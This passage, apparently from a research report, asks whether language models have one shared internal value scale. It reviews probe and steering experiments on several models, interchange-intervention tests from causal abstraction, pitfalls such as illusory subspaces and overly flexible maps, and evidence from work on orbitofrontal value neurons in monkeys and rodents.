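For Qwen3-4B, the direction from numerical reports gave a separation of 0.670 on new numerical reports and 0.648 on verbal ones, so it kept 87% of its separation above 0.5 (0.148 / 0.170). The last column of the table gives a variant of this measure for the change of history.

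| Network | Number to sentence | Sentence to number | Announced to unannounced | Same, relative to the signal in unannounced games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Every network kept at least 0.87 of the signal when the report changed from a number to a sentence, but only 0.24 to 0.55 across histories. Some of this loss arises because unannounced games contain a weaker signal in three of the networks, so even a direction derived from those games separates their outcomes less well. The last column corrects for this by dividing by the separation that such a direction achieves. After this correction, three networks still lose about half the signal. Gemma's signal was too weak from the start for any of its ratios to mean much.

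A second experiment, in which the game reported only where the wind had carried the network, points to the announcement as the cause. Li and colleagues replayed the announced games with Qwen3-4B and swapped the announcements between the good and bad versions, leaving the moves and all later messages the same. One turn after the wind, this slightly reversed the average difference in readings between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the reports of where the wind had taken the network removed only 18% of the difference, but this was a much weaker edit because the reports gave the tile's coordinates but not whether it was good or bad.

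These results count against treating the direction as a measure of the outcome's value alone. Li and colleagues accept that it could still measure a kind of value that depends on expectations, since many theories of emotion and reward hold that an event feels different when it is a surprise than when it is expected. For fitted utilities, this means that readings for the same option may differ between two conversations because of what came earlier in each.

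### Small doses, natural effects and training

Most steering experiments use whatever strength produces a visible effect. Li and colleagues instead measured how far a real announcement moves the activations along the outcome direction, then added that amount in games without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of moves in Qwen3-4B, while adding the same amount along random directions changed at most 1%, so the outcome direction has a specific effect on behaviour. But a real announcement of a bad outcome changed about 41% of moves, so most of the announcement's influence must depend on something other than this direction.

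At six times the natural amount, steering changed about half of all moves. Someone who tested only that dose might have concluded that the direction largely controls the network's behaviour. Gilg and colleagues express their doses as a share of the length of Gemma's activation vector, not of the natural gap between tasks it likes and dislikes, so it is hard to know how much of their swing from 1% to 99% an ordinary difference in preference would produce.

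Removing the direction also had little effect. When Li and colleagues removed it in one layer, the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B made different moves after good and bad announcements fell from 31.3% to 30.3%. They intervened only at the token where the model was about to move, so later layers could have recovered the information from earlier parts of the game.

They then trained Qwen3-4B in the maze with Han and colleagues' method. This reproduced the nearly opposite reward directions, whose cosine went from −0.573 before training to −0.948 after.

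| Measure in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the direction to predicting the points still to come, as a share of everything the prediction explains | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the effect of good and bad announcements when the direction is removed in three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Signal kept from announced to unannounced games | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Share of the good–bad difference undone by swapping announcements | 1.09 | 0.70 |

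Training made the direction a much better predictor of future reward, and the network came to rely on it more. The direction still depended on history, though less than before. A network can therefore contain a value-like direction that it hardly uses, then start using it after further training. So the effect of removing such a direction from one network may not hold for another network, or for a later version of the same one.

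The comparison is based mainly on one training run. In a second run, with fewer mazes per step and a different learning schedule, the direction's contribution to predicting future points rose only to 9%.

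## What evidence would establish one shared scale?

Local rules can produce both accurate probes and successful steering. To establish a shared scale, researchers therefore need experiments in which a system with a shared scale would behave differently from a system of local rules. The earlier example, a system that ranks three numbers of lives and three sums of money, is small enough to work these experiments out in full.

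### Changing the value of one outcome

The fitted utilities of the six outcomes run from 0 for $10 to 5 for saving 100 lives. Two different systems could make the choices these utilities were fitted to. A one-scale system stores the six numbers and picks the outcome with the higher number. A three-rule system picks more lives when both outcomes save lives, more money when both offer money, and the outcome that saves lives when only one does.

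Suppose saving 10 lives has a utility of 4, and an experimenter finds what seems to be its internal value and lowers it. In the three-rule system, the rule for lives compares this value.

| Value lowered by | New losses for "10 lives" in the one-scale system | New losses in the three-rule system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 1.5 | 1 life | 1 life |
| 2.5 | 1 life, $100,000 | 1 life |
| 3.5 | 1 life, $100,000, $1,000 | 1 life |
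| 4.5 | 1 life, $100,000, $1,000, $10 | 1 life |

The three-rule system chooses saving 10 lives over money at every dose. As the dose rises, the one-scale system starts to choose money over saving 10 lives, first for the largest sum and then for each smaller sum in turn.

The dose needed to change each choice also helps test for a shared scale. The fitted utilities of 10 lives and 1 life differ by 1, so the dose that changes the choice between them should show how much steering equals one unit of utility. The choices against money should then change at two, three and four times that dose, with no further adjustment. The test works only if the spacing between fitted utilities is meaningful, so they must come from graded choices or gambles, not from counting how often each option wins.

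The experimenter would learn less from raising the value of 10 lives, because that option would start to beat 100 lives in both systems and already beats every sum of money. But raising a value can distinguish the systems when choices are probabilistic. If the difference between two random draws has a standard deviation of 1, the one-scale system picks 1 life over $100,000 84% of the time and over 10 lives 16% of the time. Raising the value of 1 life by 0.5 should increase these figures to 93% and 31%. In a three-rule system that started with the same percentages, only the choice between 1 life and 10 lives should change.

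### Removing and copying values

Removal also affects the two systems differently. If the experimenter sets all six values in the one-scale system to the same number, the system has no basis for choosing, so all 15 pairs should end in even splits or follow a habit such as answering "A". In the three-rule system, erasing the number of lives affects only the three pairs that compare lives, erasing the sum of money affects only the three that compare money, and erasing the marker for the kind of outcome affects the other nine. The experimenter therefore learns more from which choices are disrupted than from how many.

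A more demanding experiment copies one outcome's value into another. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, replace part of its internal state in one run with the same part from the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If the network has a shared scale, giving option x the value of option z should make x do as well as z would against any third option y:

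choice(x with z's value, y) = choice(z, y)

Researchers can test this prediction without fitting any utilities, because they can check it against the network's own choices about z. Six outcomes allow 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 such tests, and 500 outcomes allow about 124 million, so researchers could test a sample.

Interchange interventions are the main tool of *causal abstraction*, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021. The theory defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers propose a map from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing those parts always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variables. Here, the algorithm has a variable for each option's value and a final step that compares them.

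Trying to copy a value in the three-rule system shows why every third option must be tested. A probe could compute utility as 3a + b + c, where a marks whether an outcome saves lives, b is a grade for the number of lives and c is a grade for the sum of money. For saving 100 lives, a, b and c are 1, 2 and 0, so the probe's output is 5. For $100,000, its output is 2. To copy this value into the option of saving 100 lives, the experimenter shifts the activations along the probe's direction until the output falls from 5 to 2. This changes a, b and c to about 0.18, 1.73 and −0.27.

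If the system treats an outcome as money whenever a is below 0.5, it now applies the money rule to saving 100 lives. The −0.27 is lower than the 0 that stands for $10, so saving 100 lives loses to every sum of money. On a shared scale, it would have beaten $10 and $1,000 and tied with $100,000. In both systems, it loses to 1 life and to 10 lives, so an experimenter who tested only those two choices would have found perfect agreement with a shared scale.

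Copying too much can also produce a false success. Replacing everything the network represents about 100 lives with what it represents about $1,000 would make it choose as if the option were $1,000. The edit must change only the value, so the network should still answer correctly when asked how many lives the option saves. A complementary experiment swaps everything except the value. If the choice depends only on the value, it should stay the same.

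### Comparing attributes instead of options

One rival can pass every test so far. A network might use Tversky's vertical processing, comparing the options attribute by attribute with fixed weights. If w lists the weights and x and y list the options' scores, its choice depends on the sign of

w·(x − y) = w·x − w·y

If we shift the scores of x along w until w·x equals w·z, this difference changes exactly as the shared-scale hypothesis predicts, even though the network never computes w·x on its own.

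To tell a shared scale from a comparison of separate attributes, researchers have to look at where information about the two options is first combined. The parts of the network that make the comparison receive one number from each option if there is a shared scale, and several if the network compares attributes. In the second case, an experimenter could change the difference on one attribute without changing the others. A left-to-right language model can't compare the options until it reaches Option B, so anything it computes about Option A before then comes before the comparison.

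### Five requirements

These experiments lead to five requirements.

| Requirement | Result that would support it | Rival that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each option has a value before the comparison | The parts that compare the options receive one number from each | Comparing attribute by attribute, or a signal that only reflects a finished decision |
| The code is the same in every domain | A value copied from money into lives gives the right choices against both | Separate scales with a rule of precedence |
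| Irrelevant wording makes no difference | Paraphrases that leave the choices unchanged also leave the value unchanged | A direction that responds to particular words |
| Normal choices depend on the value | Changes as small as the natural differences between options have their natural effect | A direction that matters only under strong steering |
| No large bypass exists | Choices stay the same when everything except the value changes | A value signal alongside rules that override it |

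No single row is decisive. The strongest evidence would be that copying the value across domains changes choices as predicted, at natural strengths and with options that weren't used to find the value, while altering anything else leaves choices unchanged. That combination would be hard to explain without something very close to a shared scale. Checking where the model brings the two options together would address the remaining rival explanation. Accurate probes, stable readings across paraphrases and successful steering only raise confidence, because local rules can produce each of them.

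Negative results also differ in strength. If changing one outcome's value reliably altered choices within its domain but never outside it, that would be strong evidence of separate scales. If removing a value from one part of the network didn't change choices, that would be weaker evidence against a shared scale, because copies of the value may survive elsewhere.

A network may also meet the requirements for some outcomes but not others, so the copying test must succeed on lives and money specifically to support a claimed exchange rate between them.

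### Value neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have been looking for a shared scale in animal brains since the late 1990s and have tried several of these experiments. Much of their work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes.

In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, researchers infer that a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. They can then look for neurons whose firing tracks this subjective value rather than the number of drops. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found such neurons, whose firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. Other neurons signalled which juice the monkey chose, or the value of the chosen offer.

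Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the value signal for one juice did not depend on the other juices on offer. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory points out that this property implies transitive choices. The finding comes close to meeting the requirement that each option has a value before the comparison, although the evidence is correlational.

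Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues then stimulated the region with weak electric currents. Neurons there adapt to the range of values on offer, so when one juice comes in a wider range of values, each extra burst of firing should represent more value. One experiment tested the prediction that the same current would therefore favour that juice, and the monkeys' choices did shift in that direction. Like the graded doses in the table of six outcomes, this is better evidence than showing only that stimulation changes choices.

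Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, later looked for the comparison itself. They showed monkeys the two offers one after the other and stimulated the region with much lower currents, between 5 and 15 microamperes, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The current did not noticeably change how many drops of one juice were worth a drop of the other in either case, but it made choices more variable when applied during the second offer, not the first.

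The monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disturbed the comparison. They checked that it did not increase errors, slow the monkeys down or make them repeat earlier choices more often. The current might instead have made the value of the second offer noisier without biasing it. Current during the first offer had no similar effect, which counts against this, but the monkey has to remember the first value, which might recover from a brief disturbance, whereas it uses the second immediately.

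### Switching the region off

If choices depend on value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, switching the region off should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. They used light to silence neurons in the middle part of the region while six rats chose between different numbers of flavoured pellets, such as banana and bacon.

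With the area inactivated, the rats' exchange rates between flavours changed by 0.3%, although the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. Their choices did not become more variable. The inactivation did disrupt another task that depends on this area, so the method was working. Gardner and colleagues had already found that silencing the outer part of the region had no effect on choice. They think that several overlapping circuits probably support this kind of choice.

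The result was different in mice. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues silenced an outer part of the region (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020), the relative values of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. But the mice also fell back on habits, such as licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as last time. Ballesta and colleagues note that this shows the mice needed the region for normal choices, but not whether the region assigns values, compares them or both.

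A signal that can influence choices may be one of several, and the others may be enough to guide choices without it, as in Gilg and colleagues' removal experiment with Gemma. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes conflicting results from silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, and notes that other regions also carry value signals and that manipulating them affects decisions.

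Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, consider why so many brain regions carry value signals. They think it unlikely that the regions all do the same calculation, because the signals differ slightly and appear even in areas that process vision. Value might instead adjust other signals, for example by directing attention to rewarding objects. Or the brain might have several decision systems, each with its own way of valuing options.

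Even a strong signal in one region may play no role in the current task. Stott and Redish give the example of hippocampal neurons, which track an animal's location even during tasks the animal can do without a hippocampus. If several decision systems exist, they may also select different options, and something else would then have to determine which system controls the choice.

### The sceptics' case

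Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute values but doubt that it normally does so to make choices. They define value as a quantity that each option has separately, on a single scale that covers every kind of good. This is close to this report's definition of a shared scale, but they also require distances on the scale to have meaning.

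One objection from Hayden and Niv is that many supposed value signals depend on the alternatives. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal already reflects a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares. The finding that value signals don't change with the alternatives is evidence against their view, but they believe most evidence supports dependence. Some of this dependence could also occur because neurons adapt to the current range of values, which is why the two sides interpret the same kind of recording differently.

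They also warn that a neuron that encodes which option is present can seem to encode the option's value when an experiment uses only a few options. Suppose a neuron responds to three juices with three arbitrary strengths. Two of the six possible orders follow the juices' value, one rising and one falling, so a third of such neurons would appear to track value by chance. Studies of language models can avoid this mistake more easily because they can test probes on hundreds of new options.

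Another objection is that an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning algorithm that directly strengthens successful actions may leave the four actions with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always chooses the third action and gets the most juice, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the first is the worst.

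Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned to choose between two rewarding options and, separately, between two punishing ones. When later asked to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one. If they had learned the value of each option, they would have chosen the rewarding one. Their choices are consistent with having learned which option to favour in each pair. Training a language model by rewarding its answers could likewise strengthen certain answers without giving it a value for each outcome.

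Hayden and Niv propose two stricter tests. In the first, an animal sees a new combination of two symbols, each of which signals 0.1 millilitres of juice. If neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single symbol that signals 0.2 millilitres. In the second, researchers change how often the animal picks an option without changing what the option is worth, for instance by showing it more often. Neurons that encode value should not change their response. Hayden and Niv knew of no study that had done the first test. They report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes in experiments like the second.

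Both tests are partly too strict for the shared-scale claim. A second kayak may be worth much less than the first, so a network with a shared scale need not value two kayaks at twice the value of one. A fairer test would be whether the internal value of a new combination predicts the network's choices about it. The shared-scale claim also concerns whatever quantity produces the choices, so if repeated exposure makes an option more attractive, its value on that scale should change too.

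Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that people have no universal scale at all. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. The first has a higher citation score, 62 against 40, and the second has a higher teaching rating, 7 out of 10 against 4. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that it has no common measure for deciding whether 22 points of citation score outweigh 3 points of teaching rating.

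They call the standard that applies in a particular context a *covering value*. When several apply, people can choose by one of them or count how many each option wins. Counting wins can produce cycles. For example, one apartment might beat a second on location and size, the second beat a third on location and rent, and the third beat the first on size and rent.

Brain activity that follows value across many goods may represent how well each option meets the covering value that matters at that moment, so it doesn't refute this view. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they can't prove that no universal scale exists, but they argue that preference reversals and other puzzles are less surprising without one. But a shared scale that depends on context would also explain many of the reversals, so these puzzles don't show which view is right.

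A language model may get a covering value from the question it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and that question could lead it to judge 500 different outcomes by one standard. If the model computed a value for each outcome by that standard and compared the values, it would have a shared scale, at least while answering that question.

### Why the dispute has lasted

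Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, traces how each side has been able to revise its theory when new evidence appeared. Some animals with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can still learn which objects bring rewards, which seems to count against the idea that the region represents value. Padoa-Schioppa replied that the values animals use to choose need not be those they use to learn. Other researchers distinguished between updating a value and retrieving it.

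The main rival theory holds that the region represents the structure of a task, such as which rule currently applies. But monkeys with extensive damage to the region performed normally on a task that required them to track a hidden strategy. The theory's supporters also allow value to be part of what the region represents about a task, so finding a value signal there doesn't refute it. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, argue that the region isn't necessary when an animal has already experienced the values directly, and that its broader role is to predict outcomes.

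Some of these revisions may be correct, but they make it hard for any one result to settle the question. Researchers who study language models could avoid part of the problem by stating before each experiment which choices should change, in which domains and by how much. They can also repeat a trial exactly, record every activation and edit one without disturbing its neighbours, whereas a current applied to the brain may spread to nearby cells. They could still misinterpret the effects of an intervention.

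### Directions that only seem to carry a value

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even though the network does not normally use the quantity that the researchers think they changed. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A version of their simplest example has three internal units. When an option has value 3, the units hold 3, 0 and 3. The output is twice the second unit plus the third:

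2 × 0 + 3 = 3

Later steps don't use the first unit. The second is always 0, so it has no effect in normal use. Only the third carries the value to the output.

Suppose a researcher looks for the value along a direction that combines the first two units equally, and copies in the reading from an option with value 5. The units then hold 4, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The output changes because a difference in the ignored unit pushes the dormant unit away from 0. The experiment seems to have found where the network stores the value, but the unit that normally carries it has not changed. Deleting the direction also changes the output to 0, so a removal test would not reveal the mistake.

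Splitting the direction into its parts does reveal the problem. Copying only the first unit has no effect because later steps don't use it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both options. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5. In a real network, researchers can separate the part of a direction that later layers can use from the part they don't use, and check whether the usable part works alone. Another warning sign is when editing one direction in a layer has more effect than replacing the whole layer, which Makelov and colleagues found in some cases.

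Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out some intuitive and useful explanations. They argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides still agree that interventions on a direction can be informative. Researchers who propose a value direction should therefore show which earlier parts of the network write to it and which later parts read from it.

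### Several explanations of one network

Interventions may also support more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (subsets of a network's connections) could each reproduce the network's behaviour alone. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under interchange interventions.

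One researcher could therefore find a circuit in a language model that appears to compute values and compare them, while another finds a circuit in the same model that appears to compare attributes. Reproducing the model's choices isn't enough to show that either explanation is right.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, and that it may be enough for it to predict behaviour and let people control it. This partly solves the problem, because choosing between two explanations makes no difference to an exchange rate if they predict the same result for every edit and every new option. When they predict different results for some edit, researchers can make that edit and see what happens. The shared-scale claim and a rule of precedence predict different results when the value of saving 10 lives falls far enough, so researchers can test them against each other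 even if networks generally have several explanations. The tiny networks also each learned a simple function, and a large network that makes many kinds of choices gives researchers far more ways to test an explanation.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction needs a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and interchange interventions still produced the predicted outputs 100% of the time.

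Suppose a network's activations identify each outcome but contain nothing about how favourable it is. A sufficiently flexible map from activations to values could still match each outcome to its utility in a lookup table and output that number as the network's internal value. To copy in a different value, the map could change the activations into those of another outcome with that value. The experiment would succeed even though the values came from the map rather than the network.

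Most studies require the map to be linear. A linear map can't store such a table when there are many more outcomes than activations, or when it is applied to new outcomes. But a network may not represent value linearly, so a linear map could miss a real scale. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

Testing the map on new options provides a check that doesn't depend on answering this question. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that claims about what a network computes should be judged in connection with generalisation and prediction. A researcher could fit the map on options involving only lives, freeze it, and then use it to copy values between sums of money and between money and lives. A map that had memorised a value for each number of lives would have no entry for $1,000.

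The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights and on one trained to follow the three rules. It should succeed on a network trained to compute one value per outcome and compare those values. These controls would help researchers estimate how often the procedure finds a shared scale in a network that doesn't have one. Otherwise, a success on a language model could reflect the flexibility of the method.
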